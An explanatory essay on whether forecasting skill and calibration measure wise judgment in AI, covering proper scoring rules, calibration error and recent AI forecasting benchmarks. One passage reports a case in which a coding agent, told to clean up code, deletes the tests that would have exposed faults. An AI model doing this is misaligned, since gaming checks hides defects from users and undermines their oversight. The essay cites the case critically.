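# Forecasting accuracy and calibration as measures of wise judgment in AI

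## The proposal to test an AI's judgment by its forecasts

People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice on serious decisions, and they want to know how good a system's judgment is before they rely on it. One proposal is to score the system's forecasts. A tester asks it how probable various future events are, waits to see which of them happen, and scores how close the probabilities were to the outcomes. People and machines can be scored the same way. Whether the score measures judgment or only one part of it depends on what goes into a good decision.

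Suppose the mayor of a small coastal town asks an AI system whether to evacuate before a storm. The storm is two days away and may still turn out to sea. Emptying the town takes more than a day, so she has to decide tonight. Answering her well involves at least the following:

1. Noticing what is at stake. The mayor has described the harbor and the seafront houses. She has not mentioned the nursing home, some of whose residents might not survive a night on a bus.
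2. Choosing what to find out. There is time for a few phone calls, and whether the one road inland floods early may matter more than another hour spent on the storm's track.
3. Estimating probabilities: that the storm hits, and that the sea comes over the wall if it does.
4. Foreseeing what each option would do. How many people would actually leave if she gave the order? Would the road jam?
5. Weighing costs and lives. A needless evacuation costs wages and perhaps a life or two among the frail. Staying could cost far more, with a smaller probability.
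6. Deciding, which includes thinking of options nobody put in the question, such as moving the nursing home and the lowest streets tonight and leaving the rest for now.
7. Knowing when to say "I don't know", and whom the mayor should ask instead.

A forecasting test directly scores the estimating of probabilities. How much it reveals about everything else on the list is the matter in dispute.

### Practical wisdom in people and in machines

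Doing all of this well is traditionally called practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation and decide well what to do, including which ends to pursue. Aristotle calls it *phronesis* in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought it took experience, because action concerns particular cases, and he remarked that young people can be excellent mathematicians without being wise. He distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, good or bad. On his view, practical wisdom requires the good character that makes the goal right. By that standard, a superb forecaster who advised the mayor for the sake of the hotel owners' takings would be clever but not practically wise.

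*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) compares seven psychological theories of wisdom. One describes wisdom as expertise in the difficult matters of life, another as balancing one's own interests against those of other people and of society, and several include concern for the common good. In their own account, Johnson and colleagues argue that people need wisdom for intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimization cannot settle. The mayor's problem is intractable for three separate reasons: lives and livelihoods have no common scale, small differences in today's weather can send the storm somewhere else, and perhaps nobody in town has seen a storm this strong.

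People handle such problems with rules of thumb ("avoid the worst case"), with stories about how things will unfold, and sometimes with formal calculation. These methods conflict, and each fails in some cases. So a wise person also needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer their own thinking. This includes noticing that information is missing, choosing between conflicting rules, and checking whether a conclusion makes sense. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

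They then apply this to machines and argue that AI systems are weakest at metacognition. Part of their evidence was that the systems often made up an answer when they should have admitted ignorance, and misjudged both their own abilities and the strength of the evidence they had. The studies behind these findings are from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The account of what wisdom requires doesn't depend on these studies.

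Forecasting is relevant to metacognition because a probability indicates, among other things, how far to trust one's own answer. In the 2026 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* version of their article, Johnson and colleagues observe that existing tests of machine metacognition have mostly checked confidence against correctness. They consider these tests tractable and well developed, but too narrow to capture the messy problems that call for wisdom. They would rather start by giving a system social dilemmas and having raters score its reasoning.

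### Why people want to keep score

Reasoning is hard to score because fluent reasoning is easy to produce. The AI might tell the mayor that there is "a serious possibility of major flooding" and that evacuation "may be warranted". The advice looks prescient if the town floods, and no one can show that it was wrong if the town stays dry, because the AI mentioned only a possibility. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how human experts rely on this kind of vagueness. "Might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, depending on context. Experts whose predictions still fail have two classic defenses, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

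Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes both experts and language models, the text-producing systems behind today's AI assistants, as talented self-justifiers, and values forecasts because a good or bad prediction gives new information about the justification. Johnson and colleagues cite findings that a model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced it. A rater who reads only the explanation may therefore be misled about how the model reached its answer, but a persuasive explanation cannot change whether a forecast was right.

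To use outcomes in this way, a tester needs resolvable questions, meaning questions with a date and criteria by which anyone can later determine the answer. "Will the tide gauge in the harbor read above three meters at any time before midnight on Thursday?" is resolvable, but "Should I evacuate?" is not. The forecaster answers with a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.3, or 30%. One answer proves very little, since a 30% event may or may not happen. But if, over hundreds of answers, the events a forecaster gave 30% happened about 30% of the time, and likewise for its 70%s and 90%s, the forecaster has good calibration. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system could achieve it by giving every storm the historical average, without giving the mayor any information about this particular storm. The next section covers scoring rules that reward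 more than calibration.

One of the two usual standards for judgment is whether it matches outcomes, which Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call correspondence in *How generalizable is good judgment?* The other is coherence, whether a person's judgments fit together under the laws of logic and probability. A perfectly coherent adviser could still be wrong about every storm, so people who want advice understandably care about correspondence.

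### From political experts to language models

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions in a project that began in the 1980s and ran for almost twenty years. Harford recounts that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" could mean. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that experts were given three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according to how likely they thought each was.

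Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In the opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he remarks that nobody finds it odd for experts to play a prominent part in debates, but that it is odd to keep score of them. The 284 experts in his study made about 29,000 predictions. They were overconfident, showed hindsight bias and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Experts with a strong need for settled answers were especially likely to exaggerate how well they did on long-range questions in their own field.

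The study's results don't prove that nobody can forecast. Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out that it gave experts no particular reason to do their best, since they were anonymous and there were no public winners. From 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which five research programs competed on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock and Mellers, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of untrained forecasters working alone by 60%. Training improved forecasts by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets.

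Each year the project took its top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. As a group, they did not fall back toward the average the following year, though skeptics had expected their luck to run out. If the scores had reflected only luck, the rankings would have reshuffled every year, so a forecasting score seems to measure something lasting about individuals that they can partly learn.

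The Good Judgment Project's name already linked forecasting skill to good judgment, and others made the link explicit. In a 2020 survey, leaders of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, ranked judgment first among the traits they wanted in new members. The survey defined judgment as "weighing complex information and reaching calibrated conclusions". *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* (Todd, 2020) used much the same definition and drew mostly on research about forecasting. Including calibration in the definition may make the proposal look better than it is, because anyone who accepts the definition has already agreed that a calibration test covers a good part of judgment. One survey respondent objected that the definition, taken literally, was much narrower than what people meant by the term.

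People close to these circles extended the idea to AI. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt launched a prize for essays on automating wisdom, by which he meant roughly thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* describes the typical failure as a plan whose steps are each clever but which no longer serves its original purpose, and asks entrants how to build metrics for such things. Lukas Finnveden proposes one such metric, forecasting benchmarks, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wants AI systems that are good at understanding the world, and thinks these benchmarks would both improve that ability and demonstrate it to governments and AI companies. He suspects that scoring will catch on faster with AI than it did in the human professions, because AI developers already measure their systems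 numerically. AI systems could also write and resolve huge numbers of questions themselves, and a long record on real questions would help people decide how far to trust a system. Finnveden acknowledges that there will be no outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, so developers will have to fall back on human feedback.

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, hopes for AI systems that could answer a wider range of questions, including which companies should fire their chief executives and how to divide resources among good causes. He lists ways to check strategic thinking in response to skeptics who say AI only gets good at tasks whose results someone can check. The list includes forecasting, playing strategy-heavy games such as Civilization 5, and predicting what particular experts would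 conclude after deliberation. He admits that forecasting organizations have struggled to produce estimates relevant to anyone's decisions.

By October 2026, Harford had brought the idea to general readers. He points out that the title of Tetlock's 2005 book refers to expert judgment, not forecasting, and writes that one way to evaluate an AI system is to ask it a question nobody yet knows the answer to. But he cautions that much of the value of forecasting may lie in the thinking people do to reach a forecast, and a mayor who is given a finished probability skips that thinking.

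### Is there more to judgment than prediction?

People who favor testing judgment by forecasts may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that all judgment, apart from ultimate values, is prediction of consequences. The weak claim is that skill at forecasting is evidence of good judgment.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued for the strong claim in the discussion under *Judgement as a key need in EA*, the post where Todd had announced his article. Leaving core values aside, the commenter wrote, "it all comes down to prediction skill in some sense", and invited anyone to name a part of judgment that was neither values nor prediction. The argument starts from consequentialism, the view that actions are good or bad solely because of their consequences. If that is right, deciding whether to evacuate only requires predicting what would follow from evacuating or staying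 and using one's values to judge how good each result would be. Of two advisers with the same values, the better predictor would then give the better advice.

The commenter anticipated the obvious counterexamples. They argued that picking the right questions is a higher-level version of what good forecasters already do when they break a hard question into parts they can estimate. They also argued that deciding which errors are more tolerable is planning for catastrophe, which any good forecaster would include in the calculation.

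The best replies come from a separate discussion on the same forum, *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* (Linch, 2020), which asked for concrete differences between the two. The most popular answer put forecasting at perhaps 1% of judgment and listed more than thirty other components. Linch objected that many of these, such as knowing whom to trust or seeking out contrary evidence, are things good forecasters do all the time. That seems right, and it suggests that much of the disagreement is about how broadly to use the word "forecasting". Still, the components Linch counted as part of forecasting, in a list he did not offer as complete, did not include direction setting, agenda setting, creative thinking or designing solutions.

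Another participant in the thread, Michael St Jules, pressed the point about direction, arguing that someone has to decide which problems deserve forecasts and how much effort each should get. He did not think this was itself a forecasting problem. A defender of the strong claim could reply that it is, because the mayor should phone about the road if there is a fair chance that the answer would change her order, and she can estimate that chance like any other probability. This works for questions she has already thought of, but it does not explain how she came to think of the nursing home, which she had to do before she could estimate any probability about it.

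Linch's own answer split judgment into two parts: forming good enough models of the world within practical constraints, and making good decisions based on models that are often limited. He thought forecasting bears directly only on the first part, and doesn't capture all of that. Even the best forecasting record is worth little if the questions were useless, and in science or business it often matters more to be right where everyone else is wrong than to be right on average. The second part matters because the mayor has to decide by tonight with a rough, incomplete understanding of the consequences. A perfect predictor would not need the skill of acting sensibly on incomplete knowledge, which may be why an argument about perfect predictors leaves it out.

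Most importantly, though, the commenter conceded that judgment can never be calibrated as exactly as Tetlock's kind of forecasting. What matters in a decision is the difference between the chosen option and the best alternative, and the alternative never happens. So the strong claim, even if true, does not give a tester what they would want from it. It treats judgment as prediction in a very broad sense that includes what would have happened otherwise. Tournaments score a narrower kind of prediction, about dated events that have set criteria and that the forecaster usually does not influence.

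The exemption for ultimate values also covers more than it seems to. The commenter's example was a dispute in moral theory over whether to maximize average or total well-being, which an adviser might not encounter for years. But the mayor faces a question of value tonight, when she must weigh the risk to a few frail people on a bus against the risk to everyone who stays. Some participants in Linch's thread would use the word "judgment" only for this weighing, following a model from economics that separates judgment from prediction. People who think she owes residents an honest warning whatever the consequences reject the argument's first premise. One could save the strong claim by counting every such duty as a core value, but that would make the claim true more or less by definition.

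In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) argues against a related view, that wisdom is simply what enough intelligence amounts to. He argues that intelligence is for pursuing a given goal, while wisdom is for questioning whether anyone should pursue it. In one of his cases, a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up a collection of code, and the agent deletes the tests that would have revealed faults. This is weaker evidence against the strong claim than it may seem, because an agent that predicted well what its user would think of the missing tests, and cared, would have left them alone. The strong claim exempts values, including whether the agent cares, so Chang and the commenter may disagree less than they appear to. The case does show that even with a record of the agent's accurate predictions, the user would know little about which goals it will act on.

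The weak claim doesn't depend on this philosophy. Todd held a version of it, that forecasting is one factor in good judgment and very closely related to the whole, though judgment also includes choosing questions. Evidence can settle whether these abilities tend to occur together. AI calls for extra caution, because people who forecast well have usually developed other habits of careful thought too, while a developer can train an AI system on forecasting questions alone, and on millions of them if Finnveden's suggestion works out. The system's forecasting score could then rise without any improvement in the rest of its advice.

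Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, doubts that calibration shows much about an AI's judgment, because well-calibrated uncertainty does not establish that a recommendation respects constraints, takes account of the people it affects, or changes when it should. Piran would instead take a system through a scripted decision whose circumstances shift, and check that it revises its advice when new evidence comes in but not when someone merely insists. Later events play no part in the grading, because an outcome cannot make a justified decision wrong. If a mayor evacuates a city on good grounds and the storm turns away, her decision was still sound. A forecasting test can be scored against what happened, but Piran's test needs a panel of six, including people whom the decision would affect, to fix in advance which answers are acceptable. So far Piran has run simulations and tried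 an earlier version of the rubric on 71 records.

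## How probability forecasts are scored

Suppose the AI tells the mayor there is a 30% chance that the sea will come over the wall, and the town stays dry. The forecast was on the right side of 50%, but 5% would have been better, and a score should show by how much. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On a dry night, the 30% forecast scores 0.09 and the 5% forecast scores 0.0025. If the town had flooded, they would have scored 0.49 and about 0.90. Lower scores are better. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all their forecasts. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

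The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The 30% forecast scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if the town stays dry, and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it floods. With this score, higher is better, and the maximum is 0.

### Why it pays to report what one believes

A simpler rule would score forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, but this would reward exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus illustrates the problem with a roll of a fair die. A forecaster who believes the chance of a six is about 17% would score 0.72 on average by saying so, 0.80 by saying 5%, and even more by saying 0%.

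With a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual credence. To see that the Brier score is proper, take a forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is q and announces p. It expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects its own uncertainty. The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p = q. If the AI believes 30% but says 50% to sound less committed, its expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. The log score is also proper. In the die example, reporting the honest 17% gives an average score of −0.45, while reporting the exaggerated 5% gives −0.54.

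The two rules differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. As MacKay explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally wherever it falls, while the log score penalizes it more near 0% and 100%. Saying 1% when the true chance is 6% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025, the same as saying 50% when the true chance is 55%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the first mistake is nearly twelve times as large as for the second. A forecaster who says 0% for an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which MacKay compares to a gambler staking everything on the wrong outcome and being out of the game. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

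### Three calibrated forecasters and 100 storms

A proper score mixes together several qualities of a forecaster. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate term

To compute the parts, group together all the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same probability. Say that group k contains nₖ of the N storms, that the forecast for them was pₖ, and that a fraction fₖ of them caused floods. Across all the storms the fraction is f. Then:

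- miscalibration = the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²
- discrimination = the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
- base-rate term = f(1 − f)

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive reading of miscalibration and discrimination. He replaces each forecast with the frequency at which events given that forecast happened. If events forecast at 90% happened 70% of the time, each "90%" becomes 70%. Miscalibration is how much this correction improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall average.

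Now take 100 storms, 10 of which flood the town, and three forecasters who gave a probability for each.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for 10 storms (9 flood); 1.1% for 90 (1 floods) | 0 | 0.071 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| B | 40% for 25 storms (10 flood); 0% for 75 (none flood) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| C | 10% for all 100 storms (10 flood) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

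All three are perfectly calibrated, but C only repeats the historical average. B's forecasts show the mayor which 75 storms to ignore. A's forecasts usually pick out the floods, although A gave one flood only a 1.1% chance. How much that matters depends on how much harm a missed flood does to the town.

A miscalibrated forecaster can also beat a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose A had rounded every forecast to 100% or 0%. A's miscalibration would rise from zero to about 0.001 and the Brier score to 0.02, still far better than B's. But A's log score would be minus infinity, because A would have called a flood that happened impossible. Anyone who cares a great deal about misplaced certainty has reason to check both the Brier and log scores.

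Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that users can correct calibration statistically after a forecast is made, but can't improve discrimination this way. If events an adviser gives a 90% chance happen 70% of the time, the mayor can learn to treat that adviser's 90% as 70%. She can't fix C's forecasts this way, because C always says 10%. The correction also requires a long record and an adviser whose habits stay the same.

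Researchers often measure discrimination separately, using AUROC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes it for a language model's answers as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For the storms, it is the chance that a random flood got a higher probability than a random dry night, with ties counting half. C gets 0.5, the same as guessing, while B gets 0.92 and A gets 0.94. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would not change it.

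Murphy's split works well for storms because they are all the same kind of event. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that it doesn't easily apply to tournaments that mix elections with oil prices and let people update their forecasts.

### Expected calibration error

Studies of AI systems often report calibration on its own, as expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and how often the events happened. The error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. When a language model answers factual questions, the forecast is its confidence in an answer, and the actual frequency is the share of answers that are correct.

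C would get a perfect score of zero. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model could get the same score by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. They add that calibration is always a property of a forecaster and a set of questions together. C's 10% is right on average over 100 storms. But 40% of the 25 storms that B singled out caused floods, so C's forecast was far too low for those and too high for the other 75.

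The choice of bins can also distort the measured error in either direction. If a bin is too wide, opposite errors inside it cancel. Suppose 36 of 50 events forecast at 62% happen, and 34 of 50 events forecast at 78% happen. The first forecasts are 10 points too low and the second are 10 points too high, so the events rated less likely happened more often. In a single bin from 60% to 80%, however, the average forecast and the frequency are both 70%, and the measured error is zero.

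Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few events and chance can look like miscalibration. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but with four tosses in a bin, the gap between the forecast and the frequency of heads will average 19 percentage points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 examples and the usual 15 bins of equal width, the standard measure consistently showed a large error. They found that bins holding equal numbers of examples gave more accurate estimates. A reported calibration error therefore means little without the number of examples and the binning method. Comparing figures from studies that binned differently is risky.

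### Comparing scores across questions

Few readers have a feeling for whether 0.06 is a good Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Brier Index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. An index of 70 matches the score of a forecaster who said 70% for everything that happened and 30% for everything that didn't. It doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right, since someone who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything else would be on the right side of 50% every time and have an index of 51.

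Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, then corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting 0% or 100%. This incentive to exaggerate weakens quickly if the scorer averages the Brier scores over many questions before taking the square root. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to reporting honest probabilities. Averaging first also ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does.

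On the storm record, A's index is 86, B's is 76 and C's is 70. C knows nothing about any particular storm, but C's index is slightly higher than the 68.9 that Harford gives for a typical superforecaster on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. C benefits from easy questions, since floods are rare and a low forecast is usually nearly right. If half the storms had caused floods, a forecaster who always stated the average would have an index of 50.

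One remedy is to measure how much each forecaster improves on a reference forecast. For the storm forecasts, C could be the reference, and A would then reduce C's score of 0.09 by 79% and B by 33%. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the reference. In Siegert's example of forecasts of European summer temperatures, the apparent improvement falls by nearly half when the reference is a simple projection from the previous summer instead of the long-run average. MacKay doubts that any such rescaling makes scores from different sets of events fairly comparable.

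Another remedy is to compare each forecaster with the others. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If A, B and C give a 90%, 40% and 10% chance that a storm will flood a town, and it does, A gets about +150, B +29 and C −179. The scores on a question always add up to zero. Nobody gains from choosing easy questions, because everyone else finds them easy too, but a forecaster can get a high score just because the others are poor forecasters.

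Neither remedy is enough when forecasters have answered different questions, as happens with AI models released a year apart. Harford contrasts asking whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with asking whether Vladimir Putin will still be Russia's president at the end of 2030. A model given mostly questions like the first would look wiser than it was. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe ForecastBench's adjustment for this in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It estimates each question's difficulty, subtracts that from the forecaster's Brier score on the question, and adds back a constant to restore the familiar scale. For questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, the difficulty is the market's own squared error. A forecaster who scores 0.25 where the market scored 0.30 gets credit for doing better than the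 market on a hard question. For other questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty and skill together, which works less well the fewer questions the forecasters have in common.

The adjustment has side effects. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made all the forecasts in July 2024. The index fell because the average difficulty of the question pool had risen, which changed the constant. Dominus also found that when a question is harder for the market, the average forecaster's Brier score rises by only about two-thirds as much as the market's. Subtracting the market's whole error therefore overcorrects, and gives too good a score to an average forecaster who happens to get hard questions.

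### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Even on identical questions, the worse forecaster may win by luck. Suppose one forecaster says p and another says r. The difference between their Brier scores is:

(p − y)² − (r − y)² = (p − r)(p + r − 2y)

Chance enters only through y, and the closer the two forecasts are, the less the outcome can move the difference. MacKay uses this to put a limit on the luck. If the forecasts typically differ by δ (the root-mean-square difference), then over N independent questions the standard error of the difference between their average scores is at most:

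δ/√N

If one forecaster knows every true probability and a rival is always 10 points off, the rival's Brier score will be worse by 0.1², or 0.01, on average. Over 100 questions, the standard error of this gap can be as large as 0.1/10, or 0.01, which would give the rival about a 16% chance of winning. After 400 questions, the standard error is at most 0.005 and the rival's chance falls to about 2%. If the rival were only 5 points off, it would take 1,600 questions to reach the same confidence. Real forecasters are all somewhat wrong, which usually makes the gaps between them smaller and the necessary number of questions larger. Even A's lead over B, which looks very large in the table, is slightly less than two standard errors by this cautious formula.

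In simulations from Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, 100 independent questions were enough to detect a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Twenty questions about the same election provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones, because one surprise can determine the answers to all of them.

Luck matters even more when there are many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecaster never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many less accurate ones happened to err in the right direction repeatedly. The effect weakened when Aldous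 made even the best contestants somewhat inaccurate, and real people's errors are less independent than he assumed. Still, finishing first among many contestants is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

A prize for first place also undermines proper scoring rules, which guarantee only that honest forecasts get the best *average* score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster facing many questions that depend on an evenly balanced presidential election. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer the other questions as if that candidate were certain to win. It would score terribly if it picked wrong, but its even chance of picking right and scoring extremely well would make it much more likely to come first than a calibrated rival.

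The superforecasters' lasting success is stronger evidence of skill than a single win. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65. The project's Brier scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as the scores used here, so always saying 50% scores 0.5. The best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14, which would be about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. Statements that one group beat another by 60% seem to mean that its Brier score was 60% lower, so they need no conversion.

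## How well AI systems forecast, and what their scores measure

The AI systems that do best in forecasting contests are usually language models inside a program that makes them do research before they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, outlines the system of the company Cassi AI, which then led the ForecastBench leaderboard. If the mayor asked such a system whether the sea would come over the wall, it would work roughly like this:

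1. It breaks the question into smaller ones (how high will the tide be when the storm arrives?) and turns them into search queries.
2. It fetches current information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models read what is left, and each gives a probability with its reasons.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

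The in-house bots in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) are simpler. Each searches the news, runs the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and combines the five answers. The prompt includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer. It also includes a statement that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A person supplied that judgment, and every model that runs the prompt benefits from it.

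A forecasting score measures a whole system, including its search tools, its instructions and the time it spends. When Metaculus compared eight models with versions that reasoned for longer, the longer-reasoning version scored better every time. Metaculus's best in-house bot came 18th of 173 in spring 2026, behind entries with more elaborate research programs and often newer models. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems, so the top leaderboard scores don't measure the forecasts a mayor would get from an ordinary chatbot.

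### How the two main tests work

ForecastBench sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Bastani and colleagues explain that a program generates half of them from public data. One example is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record a month from now. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and include questions such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. On the main leaderboard, entrants may use any tools. They also see the market's price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents amounts to a forecast of 36%.

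ForecastBench's human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's AI systems never answered those questions, so ForecastBench compares them with the superforecasters indirectly, by adjusting scores for question difficulty. On the data questions, this adjustment depends on a chain of older models that answered overlapping sets of questions.

Metaculus's test, FutureEval, gives people and bots the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026 a new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus had picked for their track records, answered 99 of the questions that counted. They had three days for each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see them. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on other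 questions, so a bot could not earn its place through luck on these 99. For yes-or-no questions it took the median forecast of each team and compared them with what amounts to a Peer score for two contestants:

100 × ln(b/h)

Here b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened, and h is the probability that the human team (the Pros) gave to it. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

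### Results through late 2026

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score in every tournament so far.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
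| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 that they gave it 59.8%. The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data were consistent with a modest lead for either side, but not with a lead as large as the one in 2025.

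The Pros were closer on 64% of the spring questions, but the teams nearly tied because the bots tended to win by more when they won. The best individual forecasters are still human. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. Adding more bots to the team eventually stops helping. A team of all 274 summer entries scored −12.08, presumably because the weak entries pulled the combined forecast away from the forecasts of the good ones.

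The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in the spring, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer round. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading on August 20, with a human second. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By November, Alexander counted the Cup among the tests on which AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans.

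With only fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Partway through the summer, only two of the humans in the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, along with two of the bots, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. A high rank in an open contest can also overstate an entrant's skill. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of eleven of its own analyses, reports that an in-house bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

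The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Nine months earlier, it had extended the trend line and projected parity for November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like skill than data questions, because many market questions concern one-off events, while looking up many figures helps on data questions.

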